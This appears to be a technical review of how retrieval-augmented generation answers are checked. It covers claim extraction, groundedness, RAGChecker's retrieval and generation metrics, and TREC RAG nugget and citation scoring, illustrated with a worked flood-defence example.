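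*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits sentences only when they seem complicated. Its program maps the factual links between the people, places and things in a sentence. If the map is compact and connected, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each link with the full sentence in view. If some links remain uncertain, the program turns them into a new claim and searches again.

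On the same set of long responses, this method checked an average of 18 units per response, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE, and made 26 language model calls per response, compared with 45 and 125. On sentences that both this method and VeriScore covered, its balanced accuracy was about the same as VeriScore's when the only labels were "supported" and "not supported" (0.738 compared with 0.744). It was higher than VeriScore's when "contradicted" and "undecided" were separate labels (0.571 compared with 0.518). Checking whole sentences therefore took much less work without an obvious loss of accuracy, at least with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

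### Lost qualifiers and pronouns

A claim extracted from its sentence can lose its meaning. FActScore's extractor produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to. VeriScore's use of surrounding sentences and Claimify's rewriting both address this.

A missing qualifier is harder to spot because the claim still looks complete. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine an answer saying that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search then found that he opposes healthcare regulation, the checker would reject a claim the answer never made.

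They tested for this by writing a fuller version of each claim and checking both versions separately. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Some of those differences probably came from the searches, which could return different pages for the two versions. A groundedness check would avoid that problem because it uses the same chunks each time.

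People who read the extracted claims find fewer serious faults. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 needed more context, and the extractor missed three claims. *VetScore* (2026), a measure for veterinary answers, reports faults in how 11 of 120 segments were split into claims, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting these splits changed the scores of the 11 segments by 0.07 on average, but changed the average score for all 120 by only 0.006.

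Rewriting can also hide errors. A language model might quietly correct a wrong date while rewriting a claim, and the checker would then pass the corrected claim. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the extractor to copy claims as written, even if they seem wrong or contradictory. But it allows at most ten claims per answer, so at least two of the twelve claims in the flood-defence answer would go unchecked. *AgenticFinBench* allows rewritten claims but links each one to the exact words in the answer, so a reader can compare the two.

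The retrieved text may need rewriting as well. Chunk 6 supports the claim about the appeal only because it refers to "the town" without naming it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) summarises several documents by extracting claims from them and restoring missing names, places and times. In the flood example, this could add the other town's name to the evidence and expose the mismatch. The model might restore the wrong name, so the method keeps a word-for-word quotation beside each rewritten claim and drops any claim whose quotation it can't find in the document.

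### Support in several chunks, and conclusions that no passage states

Suppose the answer includes the claim that the wall went £2 million over budget. Chunk 1 gives the final cost of £14 million and chunk 4 gives the original budget of £12 million. The chunks support the claim only when combined. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that their method can miss such cases because it scores each passage separately. Ragas and TruLens give the judge all the chunks at once when they check groundedness, so the judge can subtract one figure from the other.

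Retrieving more evidence doesn't always help catch unsupported sentences. Wang and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4o-mini and ten search results per sentence. Without a second check, it caught only 16.1% of the unsupported sentences, and doubling the number of results reduced that to 10.9%. With ten results and a new search for the uncertain parts, it caught 52.0%, but the share of supported sentences it correctly accepted fell from 94.5% to 88.9%.

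In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied how to present evidence with the parts of a claim. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and people selected the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each one. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true or false.

| What the model received | F1 |
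|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Smaller claims with another run's predicted verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Smaller claims with another run's predicted verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |
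| Smaller claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |

The best result relied on people to choose the evidence and supply the correct verdict for every smaller claim, which an automatic checker can't do. With predicted verdicts and repeated evidence, splitting the rumour worked much worse than leaving it whole. Akhter and colleagues combined the verdicts into one decision about a rumour, whereas a groundedness check can leave them separate. Their result is still a reason not to assume that smaller claims are always easier to judge.

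Some statements are conclusions rather than facts that a passage could contain. Song and colleagues quote the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Splitting this claim would separate the impeachment from the precedent, and the claim is about the connection between them. Leaving it whole makes the evidence harder to find, because a search may return pages about the impeachment that never discuss the precedent.

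Two checkers can give the same conclusion opposite scores. In one RAGVUE test, the question was whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and the answer was "No", followed by an admission that there was no strong evidence. Ragas scored the answer 1.0 for groundedness, while RAGVUE scored it 0.0 because the retrieved facts did not lead to that conclusion. RAGVUE's verdict is more useful here. However, Murugaraj and colleagues compared the two tools with each other rather than with human verdicts, so the example doesn't show how often a strict checker rejects a reasonable inference.

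A practical compromise is to record the facts and the reasoning separately. For the budget claim, the checker could quote both figures, show the subtraction and label the result as an inference. For the Johnson claim, it could confirm the impeachment and mark the precedent as not found.

### True claims that mislead together

Even checking every claim correctly can miss a false impression. Suppose the builder finished the flood wall and left the site in May, and a floodgate leaked the following January. An answer might say, "One of the floodgates leaked in the January flood. The builder left the site." Both statements are true, but a reader would probably think the builder left because of the leak.

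*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MontageLie to test this. The benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account in the shuffled order, adding each event as if it came next. In the paper's example, Mike's violence comes before his break-up with Amy and her outing with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

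Each checker scored the faithful and misleading accounts against the original text. The table gives the chance that a checker would score a randomly chosen faithful account above a misleading one, averaged over four levels of difficulty. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Unit it judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6% |
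| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. Its extractor removes the order of the sentences before the judge sees the claims, so this failure would remain even if every verdict were right. A stronger extractor could turn a relation marked by "because" or "after" into a separate claim, as *AgenticFinBench* does with causal statements. But the flood-defence sentences contain no such word, and the false impression comes only from their order.

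Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to put the order back. It separates events from descriptions, checks both against the source, and compares the order of the correct events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the share of facts that are events. The order score is 1 when every pair of events is in the right order and 0 when every pair is reversed. Suppose an answer has four events and eight descriptions, all supported, but three of the six possible pairs of events are reversed. FActScore would give it 1.0, while DoveScore would give it (1/3 × 1 × 0.5) + (2/3 × 1) = 0.83.

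DoveScore was far better than FActScore, but only about one percentage point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text. Both results are poor. On the subtlest changes, where most events stayed in their original order, DoveScore scored 57.9%, slightly below the 59.2% of the best whole-text judge, Qwen3-32B. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so current judges may do better. The benchmark also consists of stories, in which order matters more than in an answer about the cost of a wall.

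## How can claim checks show whether retrieval or generation failed?

Checking the flood-defence answer against the chunks shows which statements lack support. To decide what to fix, a developer also needs a reference answer to tell which statements are wrong, what is missing, and whether the search or the language model was at fault.

Ru and colleagues designed RAGChecker to use one. The framework extracts claims from both the system's answer and the reference answer. A judge model then makes four comparisons:

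- the answer's claims with the reference answer, to find which are correct
- the reference claims with the answer, to find which are present
- the answer's claims with every chunk, to find where each could have come from
- the reference claims with every chunk, to find what the search returned

For the running example, this takes 12 + 10 + (12 × 6) + (10 × 6) = 154 verdicts. A chunk counts as useful if it entails at least one reference claim, and four of the six chunks do.

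### Eleven metrics from four comparisons

| Metric | Calculation | Flood-defence answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole system** | | |
| Precision | Correct claims ÷ all claims in the answer | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Recall | Reference claims in the answer ÷ all reference claims | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.64 |
| **Search** | | |
| Claim recall | Reference claims in the chunks ÷ all reference claims | 7/10 = 0.70 |
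| Context precision | Useful chunks ÷ all chunks | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| **Language model** | | |
| Context utilization | Reference claims in both the chunks and the answer ÷ reference claims in the chunks | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Noise sensitivity (useful chunks) | Wrong claims found in a useful chunk ÷ all claims in the answer | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Noise sensitivity (irrelevant chunks) | Wrong claims found in an irrelevant chunk ÷ all claims in the answer | 1/12 = 0.08 |
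| Hallucination | Wrong claims found in no chunk ÷ all claims in the answer | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Self-knowledge | Correct claims found in no chunk ÷ all claims in the answer | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| Groundedness | Claims found in the chunks ÷ all claims in the answer | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Recall and claim recall are both 0.70 here by coincidence. The answer and the chunks each contain seven reference claims, but only six are in both. The main funder is in the chunks but not in the answer, so context utilization is 6/7.

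Context precision counts whole chunks. Ru and colleagues preferred this to a finer count, such as the original Ragas sentence ratio, because even a perfect search would score below 100% on a finer count.

### Tracing the wrong and missing claims

Each claim in the answer is either correct or wrong, and a wrong claim appears in a useful chunk, in an irrelevant chunk or in none. Four of the metrics therefore account for the whole answer:

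precision + noise sensitivity (useful) + noise sensitivity (irrelevant) + hallucination = 7/12 + 2/12 + 1/12 + 2/12 = 1

Under the published formulas, however, a wrong claim that appears in both kinds of chunk would count twice and push the total above 1. Ru and colleagues' average results add up to between 98.7% and 100.1%, so double counting seems to make little difference in practice.

Three of the metrics sort the same claims by support:

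groundedness + hallucination + self-knowledge = 9/12 + 2/12 + 1/12 = 1

Combining the two sums explains why groundedness and precision differ:

groundedness − precision = noise sensitivity (both kinds) − self-knowledge

Groundedness overstates an answer's accuracy when the model copies errors from the chunks, and understates it when the model adds correct facts of its own. In the flood-defence answer, the chunks support 9 of the 12 claims, but only 7 of the 12 are correct. The model copied 3 errors from the chunks and added 1 correct fact of its own, so groundedness exceeds accuracy by 3/12 − 1/12 = 2/12.

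A low groundedness score can greatly overstate how much a model invents. In sample results from the RAGChecker tutorial, groundedness is only 70.8%, but self-knowledge is 25.0% and hallucination is 4.2%, so about six in seven of the unsupported claims were correct. Whether correct but unsupported claims are acceptable depends on the user.

The missing claims can be traced in a similar way, using a sum that follows from the definitions:

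recall = (claim recall × context utilization) + share of reference claims that only the model supplied

For the running example, this is (7/10 × 6/7) + 1/10 = 7/10. The search missed three reference claims, all about the flood, but the model supplied one of them itself. The model also left out one of the seven claims that the search found. The answer therefore lacks three reference claims, two because of the search and one because of the model.

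The tutorial suggests a repair for each kind of poor result:

| Result | In the flood-defence answer | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low claim recall | The chunks contain nothing about the flood | Use a better retriever or return more chunks |
| Low context precision | Two chunks describe another town | Return fewer chunks |
| Low context utilization | The answer omits the main funder | Prompt the model to find and use relevant information |
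| High noise sensitivity | Two claims are out of date and one is about the other town | Add reasoning steps to the prompt |
| High hallucination or low groundedness | Two claims about the flood are invented | Prompt the model to use only the retrieved text |

A developer can't apply these suggestions one by one. Two of them conflict. Returning more chunks may find the missing facts but will probably also bring in more irrelevant text. A stricter prompt might stop the model from inventing claims about the flood, but the resident would still learn nothing about it. Finding a document on the flood could solve both problems.

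Claim recall would be 0.70 whether the search missed a relevant document or the collection never contained one, so the developer should check the collection before changing the retriever. To fix the out-of-date statements, someone may also need to correct the documents, however the prompt is worded.

### Eight systems from 2024

Ru and colleagues combined two retrievers with four language models and tested the resulting eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains, including finance, biomedicine, novels and AI research. The BM25 retriever matches keywords, and E5-Mistral compares embeddings. Each system retrieved 20 chunks of 300 tokens. The table gives average percentages, ordered from highest to lowest F1.

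| Retriever and model | F1 | Groundedness | Precision | Noise (useful chunks) | Noise (irrelevant chunks) | Hallucination | Context utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 52.7 | 92.9 | 62.0 | 28.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 60.4 |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 50.3 | 87.9 | 61.0 | 26.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 61.4 |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 70B | 50.2 | 95.9 | 60.6 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 57.6 |
| BM25, Llama 3 70B | 46.3 | 93.2 | 59.1 | 30.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 56.2 |
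| E5-Mistral, Mixtral 8x7B | 45.7 | 95.2 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 55.2 |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 8B | 45.0 | 92.7 | 53.8 | 33.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 55.0 |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9 | 92.0 | 52.5 | 34.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 54.9 |
| BM25, Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 88.4 | 52.1 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 54.9 |

Groundedness predicted overall quality poorly. The most grounded system ranked third on F1, just 0.1 points behind the least grounded system, which ranked second. Across the eight systems, F1 correlated at about 0.2 with groundedness and about 0.9 with context utilization. Eight systems are too few for precise correlations, but Ru and colleagues also identify context utilization as the model metric most closely related to F1.

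Most of the wrong claims had support in useful chunks. Wrong claims of this type made up 26% to 37% of all claims, depending on the system, while wrong claims from irrelevant chunks made up no more than about 6%. Ru and colleagues conclude that the models tended to rely on a useful chunk as a whole and mostly ignored irrelevant ones. The two out-of-date claims in the flood-defence answer also came from useful chunks.

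Better retrieval changed the type of error more than the number. Switching from BM25 to E5-Mistral raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%. For every model, hallucination fell by about a third, but errors drawn from useful chunks rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points. GPT-4's groundedness rose by 5.0 points, but its precision rose by only 1.0. A developer who tracked only groundedness would have greatly overestimated the gain in accuracy.

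If the only search metric had been the share of relevant chunks, E5-Mistral's search for questions about AI research papers would have ranked best of the ten domains, at 86.7%. But those chunks contained only 64.6% of the reference claims, the lowest figure in any domain, and GPT-4's F1 was 36.0%.

The test may have favoured GPT-4, because the same version of GPT-4 expanded short human answers into the long reference answers in seven of the ten domains, and its own answers may have resembled them. With E5-Mistral, GPT-4's F1 was on average 2.9 points above Llama 3 70B's in those seven domains and 1.7 points above it in the other three. Part of GPT-4's lead could therefore come from how the references were written, although the domains also differ in other ways.

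### More text and more detailed prompts

Ru and colleagues then tested three systems under different settings on questions about writing, finance and AI research. Retrieving more text improved the search results far more than it improved the answers.

| Change | Claim recall | Groundedness | Noise sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 chunks to 20 | 61.5 → 77.6 | 88.1 → 92.2 | 34.0 → 35.4 | 51.7 → 53.4 |
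| From 150 tokens per chunk to 300 | 70.3 → 77.6 | 91.2 → 92.2 | 34.5 → 35.4 | 52.6 → 53.4 |

Quadrupling the number of chunks raised claim recall by 16.1 points but F1 by only 1.7. Context utilization generally fell as the context grew, meaning the models used a smaller share of what the search had found. Ru and colleagues recommend a few large chunks over many small ones when the context has to stay short. For example, ten chunks of 300 tokens worked better than twenty of 150, especially on the easier questions.

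Increasing the overlap between neighbouring chunks raised context precision slightly, from 69.3% to 71.1%, but barely changed claim recall, which went from 77.8% to 78.1%, because more chunks contained the same facts.

The researchers also tried a more detailed prompt that told the model to stay faithful to the documents, use as much relevant information as possible, and reason critically about possible errors. Context utilization rose from 59.2% to 63.7% and groundedness from 92.2% to 93.6%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. F1 improved for GPT-4 and hardly changed for Llama 3.

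This result casts some doubt on the tutorial's advice to reduce noise sensitivity by adding reasoning steps to the prompt. It doesn't isolate the effect of those steps, since the same prompt also encouraged the models to take more from the documents. A developer who wants the flood-defence system to mention the main funder should still check that a new prompt doesn't also add more out-of-date claims.

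### Later uses of the metrics

Groundedness and F1 also diverge on legal questions. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) applied RAGChecker to 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. On the English questions, three systems that used BM25 had nearly the same groundedness, from 92.4% to 93.3%, while their F1 ranged from 48.2% to 60.9%. The system with the highest F1 had the lowest groundedness.

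The results for one of them, BM25 with Llama 3.1 8B, show how the metrics separate search problems from model problems:

| Metric | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | 82.9% | 65.1% |
| Context precision | 76.9% | 28.2% |
| Context utilization | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Noise sensitivity (useful chunks) | 48.5% | 24.8% |
| Noise sensitivity (irrelevant chunks) | 2.0% | 13.7% |
| Hallucination | 4.6% | 17.9% |
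| Groundedness | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 48.2% | 38.3% |

On the French questions, the search found fewer of the needed claims and returned mostly irrelevant chunks. The model also used less of what the search found, so a better retriever would probably solve only part of the problem. On the English questions, the search did fairly well, and nearly all the wrong claims came from useful chunks. Groundedness alone would have shown that the French answers were worse, but not that retrieval and generation had both contributed.

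Some groundedness scores vary little with retrieval. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for every search method it compares. With no retrieved text, the score rose to 0.978. DeepEval, the evaluation library used in the paper, penalises only claims that contradict the context, and an empty context cannot contradict any. RAGChecker's groundedness score would be zero in that case, because no chunk could support a claim.

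*Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues, 2025) uses RAGChecker's metrics to compare ways of searching company reports. The largest gains came from attaching information about the source document to each chunk before computing the chunk's embedding. In the running example, this could make the search less likely to return the chunk about the other town.

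*ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that aims to remove errors after retrieval and before generation. The program extracts claims from the retrieved documents, links those that support or contradict one another, and uses a language model to settle the most important conflicts. The model that writes the answer receives only the surviving claims. This might help with the old and new statements about the council's debt.

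With Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, this method reduced noise sensitivity from 7.9% to 4.2% for useful chunks and from 7.7% to 4.9% for irrelevant ones. Groundedness rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, and hallucination fell from 51.4% to 33.3%. Llama 3.1 8B improved similarly.

Qwen3-4B's hallucination rate was far higher than any in the 2024 test, but the two tests aren't comparable. Niu and colleagues retrieved only five Wikipedia documents per question. Their groundedness, hallucination and self-knowledge figures for the ordinary Qwen3-4B system also add up to about 90%, although they should total 100% under RAGChecker's definitions. The figures are more useful for comparing methods within the study.

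### When a claim lands in the wrong category

RAGChecker counts any claim that the reference answer doesn't entail as wrong, even if a retrieved document supports it. Ragas' *Noise Sensitivity*, which documents a metric adopted from RAGChecker, inadvertently includes an example of this problem. An answer makes three claims about the Life Insurance Corporation of India. A retrieved document supports the claim that the company contributes to the country's financial stability, but the reference answer doesn't mention it, so the claim counts as an error and noise sensitivity is 1/3.

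The same thing would happen if the flood-defence answer correctly gave the length of the wall and the reference left it out. The claim would count as noise if it came from a useful chunk, and as a hallucination if it came from the model's training. Some of the 26% to 37% of claims that Ru and colleagues attribute to noise in useful chunks may therefore be true. This probably affects long answers more, since they have more room for correct details that the reference leaves out.

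RAGChecker also doesn't distinguish claims that a text contradicts from claims that it leaves open, a limitation that Ru and colleagues acknowledge. The difference matters for legal answers. Das and colleagues extracted 968 claims automatically. A legal expert accepted 838 of them and compared those with the relevant law, which supported 579, left 228 open and contradicted only 31. Das and colleagues also found that automatic checking was particularly weak at detecting contradictions.

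The judge's mistakes affect every metric. Ru and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the judge to extract and check claims. In a separate test, it was right about 92% of the time on answers written without documents, 78% on answers written from accurate documents and 72% on answers written from noisy documents, which are the closest match to ordinary search results. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of a consistent tendency to accept or reject too many claims.

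Adding chunks gives the judge more chances to accept an unsupported claim. Suppose it wrongly finds support in 2% of the chunks it checks, and that these mistakes are independent. An unsupported claim would then have about a 10% chance of passing with five chunks and a 33% chance with twenty. Part of the rise in groundedness and claim recall with more chunks could therefore be due to the judge's mistakes. Checking one chunk at a time can also make the judge reject a supported claim, if the support comes only from several chunks combined.

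Developers can have the judge check claims one by one instead of in batches, which Ru and colleagues describe as slower but slightly more accurate. They also need a reference answer for every question, so they can diagnose the system in detail only on a prepared test set. For live questions, which have no reference answer, the tutorial recommends groundedness, the only metric that works without one.

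Finding a claim in a chunk doesn't prove that the model got it from that chunk. The claim may have come from the model's training or from another chunk. *CUE-R* (2026) cites earlier research in which up to 57% of citations named a document that the model hadn't relied on. *CUE-R* alters a piece of evidence and measures how the system's behaviour changes. *MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers in three settings to test whether it uses relevant information and ignores noise.

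A developer could similarly test the flood-defence system by removing the chunk about the other town and running the question several more times. If the claim about the £500,000 appeal disappeared from the answers, that chunk was probably its source.

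## How are completeness and citations checked in long answers?

RAGChecker can find the claims missing from an answer only if someone has written a reference answer, which is hard for a request as broad as the effect of sport on society. The TREC RAG track's organisers instead list the facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain. They score each answer separately for the nuggets it contains and for how well its citations support its sentences.

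In 2025 the organisers set 105 requests, and systems had to attach citations to the individual sentences of their answers. Human grading is slow, and Upadhyay and colleagues report that assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, judged completeness on only 22 of the requests and citations on 17.

### Building the list of nuggets

Two models, GPT-4.1 nano and then GPT-4.1, split each request into at most ten sub-topics, and people corrected the result. Assessors then graded passages by the number of sub-topics they covered:

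- 0: unrelated to the request
- 1: related, but covers no sub-topic
- 2: covers one sub-topic
- 3: covers two or three
- 4: covers four or more

The scale measures breadth, so in the running example, a passage with the only account of how the defences performed in the flood would get a 2, while one that repeated widely available facts about cost and funding would get a 3. The grades are also hard to reproduce with models. The best automatic entry in 2025 matched the assessors' grades only 34% of the time.

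Several models then each drafted a list of nuggets from the passages graded 1 or higher, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts. The software marked each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. For the request about sport, one vital nugget was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. NIST assessors then edited the merged lists. They could reword or split nuggets and change their importance, and they matched each nugget to a sub-topic.

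The division into vital and okay nuggets dates from a TREC question-answering test in 2003, when assessors did all the work by hand. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated this work for the 2024 track, as they describe in *The Great Nugget Recall*. GPT-4o processed the relevant passages, updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long, in order of importance. The program kept the top 20. Assessors took about two and a half hours per request to write a list by hand, and about one hour to edit a draft from the model.

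### Scoring the flood-defence answer

A person or a judge model decides whether an answer states each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The strict versions of the score give no credit for a partial match:

all-nugget score = nuggets that the answer fully states ÷ all nuggets

vital-nugget score = vital nuggets that the answer fully states ÷ all vital nuggets

The 2025 track also reported sub-topic coverage, the share of sub-topics for which the answer fully states at least one nugget.

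Suppose that the ten reference claims in the running example are the nuggets, and that an assessor marks one in each part as vital.

| Part of the question | Nuggets | In the answer | Vital nugget | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 3 | Total cost | Yes |
| Funders | 2 | 1 | Main funder | No |
| Completion | 2 | 2 | Completion date | Yes |
| Performance | 3 | 1 | Whether the defences worked | No |

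The all-nugget score is 7/10 = 0.70, the vital-nugget score is 2/4 = 0.50, and sub-topic coverage is 4/4 = 1.0. The vital-nugget score is the fairest measure for the resident, since the answer doesn't say who paid most of the bill or whether the wall kept the water out. Sub-topic coverage is far too high here, because one minor point about performance is enough to count the whole topic as covered.

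The vital score depends on the labels as well as the answer. If the assessor had marked that minor point as vital instead of the point about whether the defences worked, the score would have been 3/4 = 0.75. People and models also label differently. In 2024, human assessors marked about 60% of nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o marked 66% to 73%.

The answer's five wrong claims don't affect any of these scores. Pradeep and colleagues stress that nuggets only measure recall. If the system added the three missing facts along with twenty invented ones, all three scores would be 1.0.

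### What systems scored in 2025 and 2026

Among the 20 systems that people graded in full in 2025, the best system's answers included 39% of the vital nuggets and covered 70% of the sub-topics, while the worst system's answers included 6% and covered 16%.

Changing only the judge changed these scores considerably. When GPT-4.1 checked the answers against the same edited nuggets, the leading system rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but the runner-up rose from 0.37 to 0.50 and overtook it. In 2024, GPT-4o had instead been stricter than the assessors, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

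Rankings of whole systems are more stable than their scores. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scoring with scoring by people who had edited the nuggets. The two methods ranked systems similarly by average score (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but agreed less on rankings within single requests (0.49 on average). When people supplied the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers, agreement within single requests rose to 0.66. The 2025 results show a similar pattern for the vital score, with the weakest agreement when models also graded the passages. Developers can therefore use automatic nuggets to compare two versions of a system over many questions, but the nuggets aren't reliable enough to diagnose one bad answer.

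The 2026 track tested three kinds of list. For one batch of requests, people wrote rubrics based on what they thought an answer needed. For another, assessors wrote nuggets from documents, and a program separately generated its own. The same judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked the answers against all three. The table combines vital scores from Irankhah and colleagues with those from another competing team's paper, *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the vital scores for the whole track.

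| List of points | Requests | Track's best | Track's median | Zendel's team, GPT-5.6-Sol | Zendel's team, GLM-5 | Irankhah's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rubrics | 17 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Assessors' nuggets | 25 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Automatic nuggets | 25 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The assessors' nuggets and the automatic ones covered the same 25 requests, and the answers and the judge were the same, so the difference between those two rows comes from the nugget lists. One team's answers contained nearly half of what the assessors considered vital but less than a tenth of what the program labeled vital.

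Length may explain some of this. Zendel and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher, with an average correlation between length and score of 0.42 for the human rubrics and 0.72 for the automatic nuggets. But length can't explain all of it, because Irankhah and colleagues submitted answers close to the word limit and still scored below the median.

Assessors didn't always prefer the more complete answer. In side-by-side comparisons on the first batch, they favoured Zendel's GLM-5 system over one of the team's GPT-5.6-Sol systems on 13 of 17 requests, even though the latter had higher coverage. On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 answer stated a quarter of the vital points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the other answer stated three-quarters of them and won only six. GLM-5's answers were easier to read on every request, but the size of that advantage didn't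 predict how strongly assessors preferred them. The preference reversed on the second batch, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Good points that are not on the list

Assessors have the final say over an edited list, but the competing systems' searches largely determine which passages they grade, and models select which facts from those passages to draft as nuggets. Assessors can add their own nuggets, but they do so while viewing the relevant documents, so a useful fact that no search returned is unlikely to reach the list. In a fully automatic evaluation, nobody reviews the list.

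Nugget scoring gives no credit for a good point that isn't on the list. It doesn't count the point as an error either, whereas RAGChecker would, so nugget scoring is more forgiving when the answer has space for extra points. Under a word limit, each sentence about an unlisted point takes space from one that could earn credit.

The cap on the list has a similar effect. If the documents supported 25 useful points and the program kept only 20, an answer built around the other five would appear to contain none. Gaps in the labels also limit scores. In 2026, the assessors marked no vital nuggets for two of the 25 requests, so even a perfect system could average at most 0.92 (23/25).

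A team with its own test set can partly correct for this by reading the unlisted claims in its best answers, adding the useful ones as nuggets and rescoring every system against the longer list. This takes time, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

### Citation precision and recall

An answer can contain every nugget and still give the reader no way to check them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of sentences that have such support. Gao, Yen and colleagues used these measures in 2023 for ALCE, a benchmark of cited answers, and checked for support with a small entailment classifier.

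TREC's version allows for partial support. A citation counts as 1 if the passage supports everything in the sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none. With one citation checked per sentence, the formulas are:

citation precision = sum of the support values ÷ number of citations checked

citation recall = sum of the support values ÷ number of sentences

Suppose the flood-defence answer has 12 sentences with one claim each. Nine sentences each cite a chunk that fully supports them. The other three are about the flood. One of them cites a chunk on the cost of the wall, which doesn't support it, and two cite nothing. Nine of the ten citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 9/10 = 0.90. Nine of the 12 sentences are supported, so citation recall is 9/12 = 0.75.

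Citation recall equals groundedness here only because all nine supported claims cite the right chunk. If the system had attached the wrong chunks to three of them, groundedness would still be 0.75, but citation recall would fall to 6/12 = 0.50. A reader who followed those three citations would find no support for the claims, so citation recall better measures whether people can check the answer. As with groundedness, the three wrong claims that the system copied from its chunks still count as supported.

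Deleting the bad citation would raise precision to 9/9 = 1.0 and leave recall at 0.75. Irankhah and colleagues used a program to remove citations when a judge model found no support. In their own tests, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926, but recall stayed at 0.731 because removing citations adds no evidence.

A system can also raise both scores by adding citations to sentences that hardly need them. In an example from the 2025 track, a sentence was rated fully supported although it did little more than repeat the question, saying that the impact of sport involves athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in an answer about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question,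 but not for "three months".

### Cutting the work to one citation per sentence

In the 2024 track, systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. That was too many for people to read, so assessors checked only the first one (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). The 2025 track kept this rule.

The shortcut penalises sentences that need two sources, such as the claim that the wall went £2 million over budget, which would get partial credit at best. A system could also put one good citation first and follow it with several useless ones without lowering its score. The formulas that Irankhah and colleagues give for 2026 include every citation, up to three per sentence, and average the support within each sentence before calculating recall.

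Good citations and complete answers turned out to be almost unrelated in 2025:

| System | Vital nuggets stated | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Most complete (Kun-Third) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Second most complete (LAS-agentic-RAG-agent) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Best cited (no-llm-refined) | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Across the 20 systems that people scored for both completeness and citation precision, the correlation between the two scores was about −0.1. The system with the highest citation precision was the least complete, so a team that chose on citation precision alone would have picked it. Its name suggests that it didn't use a language model to write its answers. Text copied from a passage is easy to support, but copying is a poor way to cover a request with nine sub-topics.

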